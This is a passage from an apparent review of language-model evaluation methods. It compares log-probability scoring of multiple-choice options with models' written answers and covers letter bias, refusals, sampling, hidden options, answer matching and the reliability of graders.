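Spacing is one possible cause of such failures. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a Mistral model often gave the highest probability to a bare space because the prompt ended without one. When they added the space, the model's most probable token was a digit, as their test required. Putting the space in front of each option instead can make the scoring worse. When they did this with five numerical ratings on Qwen3-4B, the combined probability of the options' first tokens rose from about 0.00001 to 0.994, but all five options now began with the same space token, so their first-token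 scores were identical.

### Answering a different question

The main experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that a scored answer can differ greatly from what the model is about to write. They quoted a reading comprehension question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and then asked the model how many out of 100 readers who had seen only a short note about the passage would answer correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

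Three Qwen3 models nearly always began by answering the quoted question. The five numbers typically had a combined probability below one in ten million, but rescaling still turned them into a normal-looking forecast. Guo and colleagues tested the forecasts with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage with a correct reader gets a higher forecast than one with an incorrect reader. The three models averaged 0.49, where chance is 0.5. With the prefilled opening "Out of 100 such readers, about", the average rose to 0.62, but the forecasts were still slightly less accurate, by squared error, than always predicting 50%.

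Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the options' first tokens before rescaling them. If this total, the option mass, is below one half, the model will probably begin its answer with a different token. The letters in the worked example have an option mass of 0.20.

A ranking can still be useful when the option mass is low. Guo and colleagues also tested a common way to measure a model's confidence, which is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is true. On one set of trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a typical probability below one in ten million on the Qwen3 models. Yet the share of that total that went to "True" distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones well, with an average AUC of 0.86. An evaluator who finds a low option mass should therefore read some of the written replies and check whether the scores still measure what they are supposed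 to.

### Refusals and answers outside the list

Refusals were a major source of disagreement on the survey questions in *My Answer is C*. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the questions, while the 70B version refused fewer than 10%. Excluding refusals still left considerable disagreement.

Factual benchmarks can trigger refusals too. MMLU has a subject called "moral scenarios", which asks whether the characters in short stories do something clearly wrong. When Llama 2 7B had to write its answers, it refused all 895 questions, although label scoring still returned a letter for each. In *Look at the Text*, the model's written answers on this subject get a perfect score for lack of letter bias because it never chose an option.

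Adding a refusal to the list does not necessarily solve the problem. *Look at the Text* tested this by adding "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to the MMLU options. For the Llama 2 and Gemma models, many label-scored answers changed, nearly 70% in the worst case, while the written answers changed much less. The label-scored choices that moved to the new options were spread fairly evenly among them, so the models may have picked them partly by chance. For Mistral 7B, about 25.5% of answers changed under both readings.

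Llama 2 tended to refuse and Mistral tended to write that no option was correct, while Gemma rarely gave an answer outside the original list. Some replies in *My Answer is C* chose two options or discussed the question without choosing, so they contained no single choice to compare with the top-scored label.

### Preferences for certain letters

A model may give a letter extra probability regardless of which option it stands for. The sample question in *My Answer is C* had this effect. It used the placeholders "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3" as options, and its answer line was "Answer: C". With this sample in the prompt, label scoring chose C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction. The real options were in random order, so the shift can't be due to their content. The written answers were spread more evenly over the letters.

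When Wang and colleagues changed the sample answer to "A/B/C", both the written answer and the top-scored candidate shifted towards A and B. In five of the six models, the original sample answer caused more disagreement between the two than the strictest instruction did. They conclude that solved examples are generally unsuitable for opinion questions, because these have no correct answer to demonstrate.

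Letter preferences also occur without a sample. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes them mainly to the letter tokens and less to the positions of the options. The balance may depend on the material, since position mattered more than the letter in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which tested three models on legal questions with the question text removed.

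The 2023 study also introduced PriDe, a widely used correction. PriDe reorders the options in a small share of the questions to estimate how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of the option's content. It then divides the letter probabilities on the remaining questions by this estimate.

Suppose the estimate for the worked example is 0.10 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.20 for D. The calculation is:

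| Letter | Share before correction | Estimated preference | Share ÷ preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | **1.5** |
| C | **0.45** | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

The scored answer changes from C to B, but the model still writes A. PriDe can remove a preference for C, but it uses only the letter probabilities at the first position, so it doesn't account for what follows "Sure".

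*Look at the Text* compared written answers with label scores corrected with PriDe. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, which had disagreement rates of 56.8% and 51.4%, the written answers showed less letter bias. The study also shuffled the options repeatedly and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if a model always chooses the same option and 2 if it chooses four options equally often. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 for uncorrected label scores and 0.68 for written answers. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 0.87 and 0.56.

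Mistral 7B was the exception, with 0.52 under both readings. It usually began its reply with the letter, so the two readings measured nearly the same thing and disagreed on only 10.2% of questions. When the question contained typos, its written answers were slightly less stable than its top-scored ones. The study suggests this is because written answers could also be refusals or rejections of every option. Four models are too few to establish a general relationship, but Mistral's result fits the explanation that written answers are more stable mainly when the model doesn't start with a letter.

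### What a letter correction leaves unchanged

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, studied letter preferences in 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, mostly using label scoring. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once under each letter. They then separated two quantities. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the rotation. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions. A common measure of bias, the standard deviation of the letters' shares among all answers, is exactly their product:

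overall letter bias = flip rate × positional skew

Overall bias equals the flip rate times the skew, because a question with a stable answer adds one choice to each letter's total, and only changing answers can make the totals uneven. A model with a flip rate of 0.40 and a skew of 0.05 has the same overall bias, 0.02, as one with a flip rate of 0.10 and a skew of 0.20, even though the first model changes its answer four times as often.

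On questions with at least three options, PriDe spread the unstable answers more evenly over the letters, lowering the skew by about a third on average, but it hardly changed the flip rate. Ok and colleagues also tested asking each question with the options in one order and in reverse, multiplying each option's two probabilities, and choosing the option with the largest product. This removed about a third of the flips.

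Stable answers can still be wrong. The reversal method raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but it also raised the share of questions with a consistently wrong answer by 6.2 points. These results also don't show that either method brings label scores closer to written answers, because the study compared label scores only with one another when it tested the corrections.

### Sampling a less probable answer

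Sampling can make the written answer differ from the top-scored one even when every reply is a single letter. If the model in the worked example could write only A, B, C or D, then at temperature 1 it would write C, the top-scored answer, 45% of the time and a different letter 55% of the time. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which examines how researchers measure misgendering by language models, derives the probability of such a disagreement more generally. The lowest possible probability depends on how dominant the most probable token is.

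Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to write the top-scored letter, C. At 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling, which raises C's probability from 45% to 60%. At 0, the model always writes C. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, treats the difference between the top-scored letter and the first generated token as relevant only above temperature 0. That is correct if the most probable token is a letter, but if it is "Sure", the two differ at temperature 0 as well.

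Some sampling rules also discard improbable tokens. Nucleus sampling, for example, draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a factual record and asked a yes-or-no question about it. The sampling rule excluded the false answer in all but 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and all but 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those remaining cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, including some where the model gave the true answer a higher probability. One sampled reply is therefore weak evidence about which answer a model ranks highest.

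A higher temperature doesn't always increase disagreement. In *My Answer is C*, raising the temperature made the written answers less consistent but lowered both the disagreement rate and the refusal rate. This may be because greedy decoding produced the same refusal every time, whereas sampling sometimes produced an answer.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Scoring the labels at the start of the reply measures which letter the model gives the highest probability without that reasoning, so the written answer may differ because the reasoning produced new information.

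An instruction-tuned model's first token may carry little information about its final answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K math problems. Its accuracy hardly changed when it had to start with less probable tokens.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions. Qwen3.6 35B scored 59.2% when they ranked the answer choices by log-probability and 85.9% when it generated its answers. Scoring the generated answers required care, because the benchmark's official settings stopped the output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced that line break during its reasoning, before giving any answer, which left nothing to grade.

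An evaluator could instead score the letters after the model has reasoned. This brings the score closer to the written answer, but partly because the reasoning often already states that answer. The score then partly measures whether the model repeats itself. When Shkolnikov scored yes-or-no answers after reasoning, about 87% of the reasoning texts had stated the eventual answer before the scored position.

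Reasoning doesn't reliably remove position bias either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated the bias for four models with and without reasoning, and it was larger with reasoning in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.172 to 2.628, and for Qwen 3 8B it also changed direction. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models used as judges favoured the last option, though much less on factual questions than on questions about which answer people would prefer. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a specialised reasoning model, showed a similar pattern, so reasoning may not be the cause.

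### How far the disagreement persists

Newer models show both close agreement and large gaps. Berriche and colleagues compared log-probability scoring with generated answers for eight models. The median gap was 2.8 percentage points, and the largest was 40.9, for Gemma 4 31B, which scored 86.6% by log-probability and 45.7% from its written answers. These gaps measure only accuracy, and part of Gemma's may come from the grader, which matched fixed text patterns. On another task in the same audit, the official grader could parse only two of Gemma's 1,000 replies.

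Guo and colleagues compared the two answers item by item. In part of their experiment, three Qwen3 models answered reading comprehension questions on 240 passages by choosing A, B, C or D. The top-scored letter matched the greedy written answer in every case where the researchers could identify a written choice. But when the prompt quoted such a question and then asked for a forecast, the same models gave almost no probability to the permitted answers. The large disagreement rates from 2024 are therefore not inevitable, but agreement on one prompt does not guarantee agreement on another.

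## What changes when the options are hidden

When a prompt doesn't list the options, a model has to produce the answer itself, and its accuracy usually falls. In most of the studies below, the model writes its answer both with and without the list, so candidate scoring cannot explain the drop. The size of the drop still matters for forced-choice results, because label scoring always shows the options and most users never supply any. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple-choice questions.

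### What a list of options provides

A model that could not produce the correct answer may still recognise it on a list. It can also rule out some of the wrong options and choose among the rest. The options show how detailed the answer should be, for example whether "a bird" is enough or the species is needed. They may also contain clues that let a model pick the correct answer without seeing the question.

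*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. With the options hidden, Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 J/K. With the options shown, it made the same mistake, got 2.88 J/K, and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. A much smaller model, trained to answer from the options alone, chose the correct option, which was the only one without a unit.

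In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain from ruling out wrong options. They merged the options from several questions about the same passage or topic into one list and had the model assign an option to each question, so that five four-option questions shared a list of 20. This should lower a model's score only if it had relied on eliminating three weak alternatives instead of recognising the correct answer. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, and Qwen2.5 7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The length of the list did not explain these drops, because every text model scored at least as high on QuALITY as with ordinary multiple choice when the researchers replaced the original wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions.

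Telling a model that exactly one option is correct also improves its accuracy. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests how well models choose explanations, compared this format with one that allowed several choices, and every model was less accurate with the second. Accuracy fell by 4 points for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and by 28 points for one with 2 billion.

### How guessing raises accuracy

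Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *p* of the questions and guesses evenly among *k* options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

accuracy with options = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*

A model that can answer 60% of the questions without seeing the options would score 60% when they are hidden. With four options, it would score 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 70% if it picked at random on the remaining questions, and with ten options it would score 64%. If it could always rule out two wrong options out of four and picked at random between the other two, it would score 80%.

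Raman and colleagues use this formula to separate guessing from other benefits of seeing the options. They take the accuracy with options shown, then subtract the accuracy with options hidden and the expected gain from guessing. They call the remainder exploitation.

The same calculation helps interpret two recent comparisons that used four-option questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) did the same with 11 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In both studies, language models graded the free answers. The last two columns apply the guessing formula to the published averages.

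| Study | Options shown | Options hidden | Hidden, plus guessing | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 82.3% | 50.9% | 63.2% | 19.1 points |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | 66% | 51% | 63% | 3 points |

Guessing could therefore explain most of the average drop on GPQA-Diamond but less than half of the drop on the medical questions. The GPQA comparison leaves out questions that some models failed to finish, mostly the harder ones. Some of the remaining drop on both tests may also come from grading errors and questions that are unclear without their options.

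Guessing also makes models look more alike. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger model scored 13.4 points higher on average with the options hidden and 10.1 points higher with them shown. The formula predicts almost exactly this change, because guessing among four options shrinks every difference in *p* by a quarter, which would reduce a 13.4-point gap to 10.05.

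### Answering without the question

To find out how much the options reveal about the answer, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They used separate sets of questions from each benchmark for training and testing.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (how a passage continues) | 25% | 93% |
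| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Two of these benchmarks were meant to improve on older ones. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, but the trained model did better on it than on HellaSwag (87%). MMLU-Pro includes extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, which lowered the chance level from 25% to 10%, but accuracy from the options alone was slightly higher than on MMLU. Machine-written options may differ from the original ones in ways that a trained model can detect.

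These results show that the clues exist, but not that every tested model uses them. Qwen3 4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone when prompted without training for the task, and 41% after training.

Models can also do well without the question by reasoning about the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options for questions from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All of them beat chance by a wide margin, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Balepur and colleagues then read the reasoning that three models wrote for 180 ARC questions. The models sometimes relied on superficial cues, but they also recalled facts, ruled out false statements and guessed at the missing question. Their guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when they then chose the correct option, and 9% of the time when they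 chose a wrong one.

One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle". Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is also correct, Gemini chose a wrong option.

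Balepur and colleagues conclude that a model's success without the question does not always indicate a flaw in the benchmark or the model. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, gives this some support. Models did much better on questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but slightly worse on questions that the toolkit flagged as having shortcuts. Whether a model relies on superficial cues or more skilful methods to choose among the options matters less for predicting its free answers, because it can use neither when the options are hidden.

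Memory is another possible explanation. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked models to reconstruct medical questions from their options, and the two best models succeeded on about a quarter of them. Those models may have seen the questions in training or inferred them from distinctive options. But familiar questions cannot account for most of the high scores, because for every model, more than half of the total were questions it answered correctly but could not reconstruct.

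*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* proposes a correction for scored answers that isolates how much the question itself shifts the probabilities of the options. Its aim is similar to that of the neutral-corrected score.

### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative to multiple choice. The tested model gets only the question and writes a free answer. A second model, the matcher, gets the question, the benchmark's correct answer and the free answer, and checks whether the answers match. The free answer can use different words and be more specific, so "Labrador" matches "dog", but it has to cover everything in the correct answer. Numbers must agree to within 1%.

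The matcher doesn't need to solve the question, which makes its task easier than that of a model judging correctness without a reference. To compare the methods, the researchers used Scott's π, a measure of agreement between two graders:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), with *P*ₑ = *m*² + (1 − *m*)²

*P*ₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and *m* is the average share they mark correct. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right and a careless grader marks everything correct. The careless grader agrees with a perfect one 70% of the time, but *m* is 0.85, so *P*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.745 and π is −0.18.

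The first test used Qwen2.5 7B's free-form answers to the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. Software can check these answers exactly, and the questions also have a multiple-choice version. The table shows how well each method agreed with the exact check on whether the model got a question right.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
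| DeepSeek V3 judging without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| The tested model judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice with options shown | 0.26 |
| Content scoring with options hidden | 0.07 |

Of the errors under multiple choice, 85% were questions that the model got right with the options but wrong without them. Content scoring was almost useless for predicting which questions the model could answer freely. One likely reason is that the model could not work through the problem before the researchers scored the options. The result comes from a single model on mathematics, so it may not apply to questions that need no calculation.

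The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often differed on which questions the model had answered correctly.

For questions with answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers independently graded about 800 free answers on each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, using web searches and calculators. The answers came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3 4B came close. Multiple choice and judging without a reference agreed less well with the humans.

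This is good evidence that a model can replace a person in comparing an answer with a reference, but weaker evidence that the resulting marks are right, because the human graders relied on the same reference answers. The study also didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once.

Answer matching changed the rankings of the 17 models compared. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while R1 Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the proprietary models rose because their developers optimise them for chat. Changing the matcher did not significantly change the rankings. These models are now old, so their rankings matter less than the finding that hiding the options can change them.

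Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice in this comparison, because models wrote longer replies when they saw the options. They typically solved the problem first, and if their answer wasn't on the list, they tried again or checked the options one by one.

### Options before or after reasoning

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied when the options appeared. In one condition, the model saw the options from the start and could reason about them. In another, it reasoned without the options, then saw them and had to answer immediately with a single letter. In a third, it never saw any options.

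Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they never saw them. The difference was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Even after the correction for guessing, nearly every model scored higher with options. When the options appeared only after the reasoning, multiple-choice accuracy was a good guide to free-answer accuracy.

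In about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, the model solved the problem slightly wrong and then chose the closest option, as Gemma did with the entropy question. The options must have helped in other ways in the remaining cases. Another test compared showing the options before and after reasoning, and subtracted what each model could get from the options alone. All but one of the models still did better when they saw the options first, so they were combining information from the question and the options.

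The second condition does not work well for most reasoning models, because they cannot answer with a single letter and start reasoning again once they see the options. The Qwen3 models were an exception, since the researchers could switch off their reasoning for the final choice. These models gained more from seeing the options early than any of the non-reasoning models.

The researchers also replaced one option with "No other option is correct", which was the right choice in 1 of every *k* questions. Reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower when given this list after their first round of reasoning than when given the ordinary list from the start. Using harder wrong options, as MMLU-Pro does, was a less reliable remedy. Beating chance from the options alone was harder for most models on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but still possible, and it was easier for two Mistral models.

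Grading may explain part of the large gap. Raman and colleagues used fixed rules to check numbers and formulas in the free answers, and such rules can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. In the multiple-choice conditions, the grading program only had to find a letter.

These findings can be reconciled with those of Eltahir and colleagues, in which the strongest models gained least from elimination. Merging the option lists leaves every correct answer in view, so it removes only the benefit of weak alternatives. Hiding the options also prevents the model from recognising the answer or checking its work against the list. In addition, Eltahir and colleagues turned extended reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, whereas reasoning was central to the other study.

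The conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model chooses often misrepresents its actual mistake. In the entropy example, an evaluator who saw only the choice of 3.2 J/K might suspect an arithmetic error, but the model's arithmetic was right and its mistake was calculating the wrong quantity.

### A case where the options make little difference

Hiding the options doesn't always lower accuracy much. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks such as scheduling a meeting or choosing an apartment for a group. The model had to decide whether to act, ask about a missing preference, ask about the group's objective, or propose the cheapest permitted change to a request that could not be met. It also had to supply the action, question or change.

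On 1,080 of these tasks, each model wrote its own response once and chose once from four complete responses, only one of which was fully correct. The table shows how often each model made the right decision.

| Model | Wrote a response | Chose from four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.7% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.6% | 83.4% |

Showing the options raised accuracy by less than 3 points for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini, probably mainly because of how the tasks are designed. The prompt contains all the relevant facts, so the model doesn't have to recall any. It also names the four possible decisions and specifies the exact form of the response, so part of the choice is visible even when the model writes its own response. An exact solver determined the acceptable answers in advance, so a valid answer wasn't marked wrong for differing from a single reference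 answer. Guessing also adds little at this accuracy, since a model that is right 94.7% of the time would gain only 1.3 points by guessing among four options on the rest.

In another part of the study, the instructions greatly affected how many responses passed every check. On 2,160 tasks from the same collection, GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time under looser instructions, but only 50.8% of its responses passed every check. When the instructions specified the exact form, the figures were 94.6% and 94.4%. Under the looser instructions, comparing complete written responses with choices from a list would have shown a gap of more than 40 points, mostly because the written responses lacked required content or put it in the wrong form.

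Claude Sonnet 5 did worse when it was given options. In the 540 tasks where it should have acted, it asked an unnecessary question or proposed an unnecessary change 89 times when writing its own answer and 174 times when choosing from the options. Well-written wrong options can evidently mislead a model as well as help it, although Li and colleagues don't establish why this affected only Claude so strongly.

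Even where the overall gap is small, decisions on individual tasks change. Showing Gemini the options corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 12 right ones wrong, a net gain of 13. Showing them to Claude corrected 29 and made 106 wrong.

Results for capable, intact models also may not apply to compressed ones. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters, harms free answers more than multiple-choice scores.

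### Questions that need their options

One objection to these comparisons is that many multiple-choice questions have no single answer once the options are hidden. "Which of the following is correct?" is impossible to answer without the list. A question about the next step in a patient's treatment may have several reasonable answers, only one of which was among the options. Marking the others wrong would exaggerate the effect of hiding the options.

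Suppose a model gets 80% of both clear and unclear questions right with options. Without them, it gets 70% of the clear questions right, but the grader accepts only 20% of its answers to the unclear ones. If 40% of the questions are unclear, its overall accuracy without options is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. Accuracy appears to fall by 30 points, but it falls by only 10 on the clear questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not remove unclear questions, so these may account for part of their 31-point fall.

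Other studies filter the questions first. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 rate how well each of the roughly 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions would work without options, and kept the 5,500 it rated at least 8 out of 10. They drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects. Two people then judged whether each question was specific enough and had only one correct answer, which left 493. For GPQA-Diamond, they skipped the automatic step, and 126 of 198 questions passed the human check.

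Raman and colleagues used simpler rules. They removed questions that contained phrases such as "which of the following" or did not end in a full stop or question mark, which left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. They then compared free answers only on questions whose correct answer their grading program could process. Rules like these take little work and are easy to repeat, but they can discard usable questions and keep unclear ones that are phrased normally.

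Filtering changes the mix of subjects. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, the share of science and mathematics questions rose, while many law, psychology and history questions were removed. Numerical questions are more likely to have a single answer, so they pass the filter more often. The filtered results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle open-ended questions in law or history. Rankings can also depend on the filter. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B fell considerably in the rankings when answer matching replaced multiple choice on all of MMLU-Pro, but not on the questions that passed the filter.

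Unclear questions do not fully explain the lower scores. On the 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that people had judged clear and specific, accuracy still fell by more than 20 points without the options, and the best models reached only about 60%.

To keep the remaining questions, evaluators can make them more specific or list several acceptable answers. They can also let the model reason without the options and show the options only for the final choice, as Raman and colleagues did with questions their program could not grade as free text. Showing the options late keeps the original subject areas in the sample, but the model still chooses its final answer from a list.

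## Grading free answers so that the two readings can be compared

Candidate scoring always returns one of the listed options, but a grader has to interpret a free answer before it can be compared with that option. If the grader misreads the answer, the comparison may show a false disagreement or miss a real one, so grading errors can make the measured disagreement rate too high or too low.

Suppose the two readings truly differ on 100 of 1,000 items, and the grader gets 5% of its verdicts wrong in each direction.

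| | Graded "different" | Graded "same" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly different | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Truly the same | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

In 1,000 items with a true disagreement rate of 10%, the evaluator would report 140 disagreements, or 14%. About a third of these, 45, would be agreements graded wrongly. Missed disagreements don't fully offset these errors, because there are nine times as many agreements to misread. Reading the 140 reported disagreements by hand would remove the 45 false ones and lower the estimate to 9.5%. In a check with 200 items, that means reading about 28 answers.

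If the grader returns the option the model chose, the evaluator can compare it with the highest-scoring candidate. A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is enough to calculate the accuracy gap, but it gives only a lower bound on the disagreement rate, because the evaluator can't detect items on which the two readings give different wrong answers.

### Text patterns

The simplest grader is a program that searches the answer for patterns such as "Answer: C" or "the correct answer is (C)". It is fast and gives the same result every time, but it fails on wording the programmer didn't expect.

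*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with human readers. Eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions in MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, under four prompts. Four people then read 1,000 of the responses and recorded which option each response gave, if any. The table shows agreement with these readers as Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100. Kappa is similar to Scott's π and also corrects for chance agreement. xFinder is a language model trained to extract answers.

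| Method | No set format | Reasoning, then set format | Set format only | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Label scoring | 74.7 | not tested | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Human readers with each other | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The label-scoring row compares the two readings directly, with people as the graders. Agreement was much higher when the prompt set a format.

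When the models reasoned before choosing, people could still read the answers reliably, but both automatic graders got worse. The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of these responses, and in 11.3% of those to science and mathematics questions. These failures hid the benefit of reasoning. Average accuracy was 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with the set format alone when graded by the patterns. It was 60.3% with reasoning and 58.0% with the set format alone when graded by xFinder.

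Patterns can also fail after finding the answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) prompted 36 open-weight models to end their responses with "Final answer:" and their choice. On multiple-choice tasks, pattern grading understated the accuracy of Qwen3 32B by 23.8 percentage points, which lowered its rank by about 18 places. Responses the program could not parse accounted for only 0.5 of those points. The rest came from responses where it extracted some text but failed to match it to the correct answer. A low share of unparsed answers is therefore weak evidence that the grading worked.

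The errors also vary between models. In *ABCD* (2026), the main pattern matched more than 95% of outputs for most models but only about 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models.

Pattern matching can still be the better choice when answers follow a simple format. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that human checkers found a model judge too lenient on multiple-choice answers, so the researchers switched to rules that extract the answer letter. These rules failed to find an option in only 1.5% of 345,600 responses.

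### Likelihood, strict, soft and free answers

A set format makes answers easier to grade, but it can change them. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared four ways of getting an answer. In the likelihood mode, they appended each candidate to the prompt and took the one with the highest log-likelihood. In the strict mode, they told the model to write only "Final answer:" and its choice. In the soft mode, they asked for the same ending but let the model reason first, and in the free mode they set no format. The table shows average accuracy across the models.

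| Benchmark | Likelihood | Strict | Soft | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.9% | 59.4% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| ARC, harder part | 46.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% | 75.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 21.1% | 38.0% | 44.3% | 42.6% |
| GPQA | 25.9% | 32.3% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| GSM8K (no options) | – | 43.1% | 73.6% | 73.6% |

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that likelihood scoring severely understates what these models can do. Reasoning probably explains little of the gap on MMLU, because the strict mode also asked for the answer alone and still scored 19.5 points higher than likelihood scoring. On GSM8K, where most problems take several steps, the strict mode lowered accuracy by 30.5 points.

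The soft mode is a reasonable compromise for a free-generation check because it lets the model reason and still marks the final choice. The free mode better reflects what users will see if they don't specify a format.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier trained on example answers can handle more varied wording. The one Wang and colleagues trained for *My Answer is C* was 99% accurate, compared with 55% for string matching. But classifiers have trouble with responses that contain no clear choice.

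Molfese and colleagues tested xFinder on 1,000 responses whose reasoning supported one option but whose final answer named another, and on 1,000 that argued for several options. The larger version of xFinder recognised only 1.9% of the first group and 10.9% of the second as having no valid answer.

In another test, the researchers gave xFinder texts that listed all the options without choosing one. On MMLU-Redux, the larger version still returned an option in 15% to 59% of cases, depending on the wording. Between 68% and 75% of those options were correct, far above chance, so it was evidently solving the questions itself. This error is hard to spot in a free-generation check because, if the scored answers are usually correct too, the grader's own correct answers will look like agreement between the model's scored and free answers.

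The classifier in *BERT-as-a-Judge* only decides whether a model's response is correct, given the question and a reference answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained it on about a million responses labelled by a larger language model. On multiple-choice tasks it matched that model's labels 97.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for text patterns. The classifier has 210 million parameters and takes about 0.2 seconds per response on a laptop processor.

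The grader returns only "correct" or "incorrect", so it cannot measure the full disagreement rate. An evaluator could try giving it the scored answer as the reference instead of the correct answer, so that "correct" would mean "same as the scored answer". The grader was not trained for this use, so the evaluator would need to validate its judgments first.

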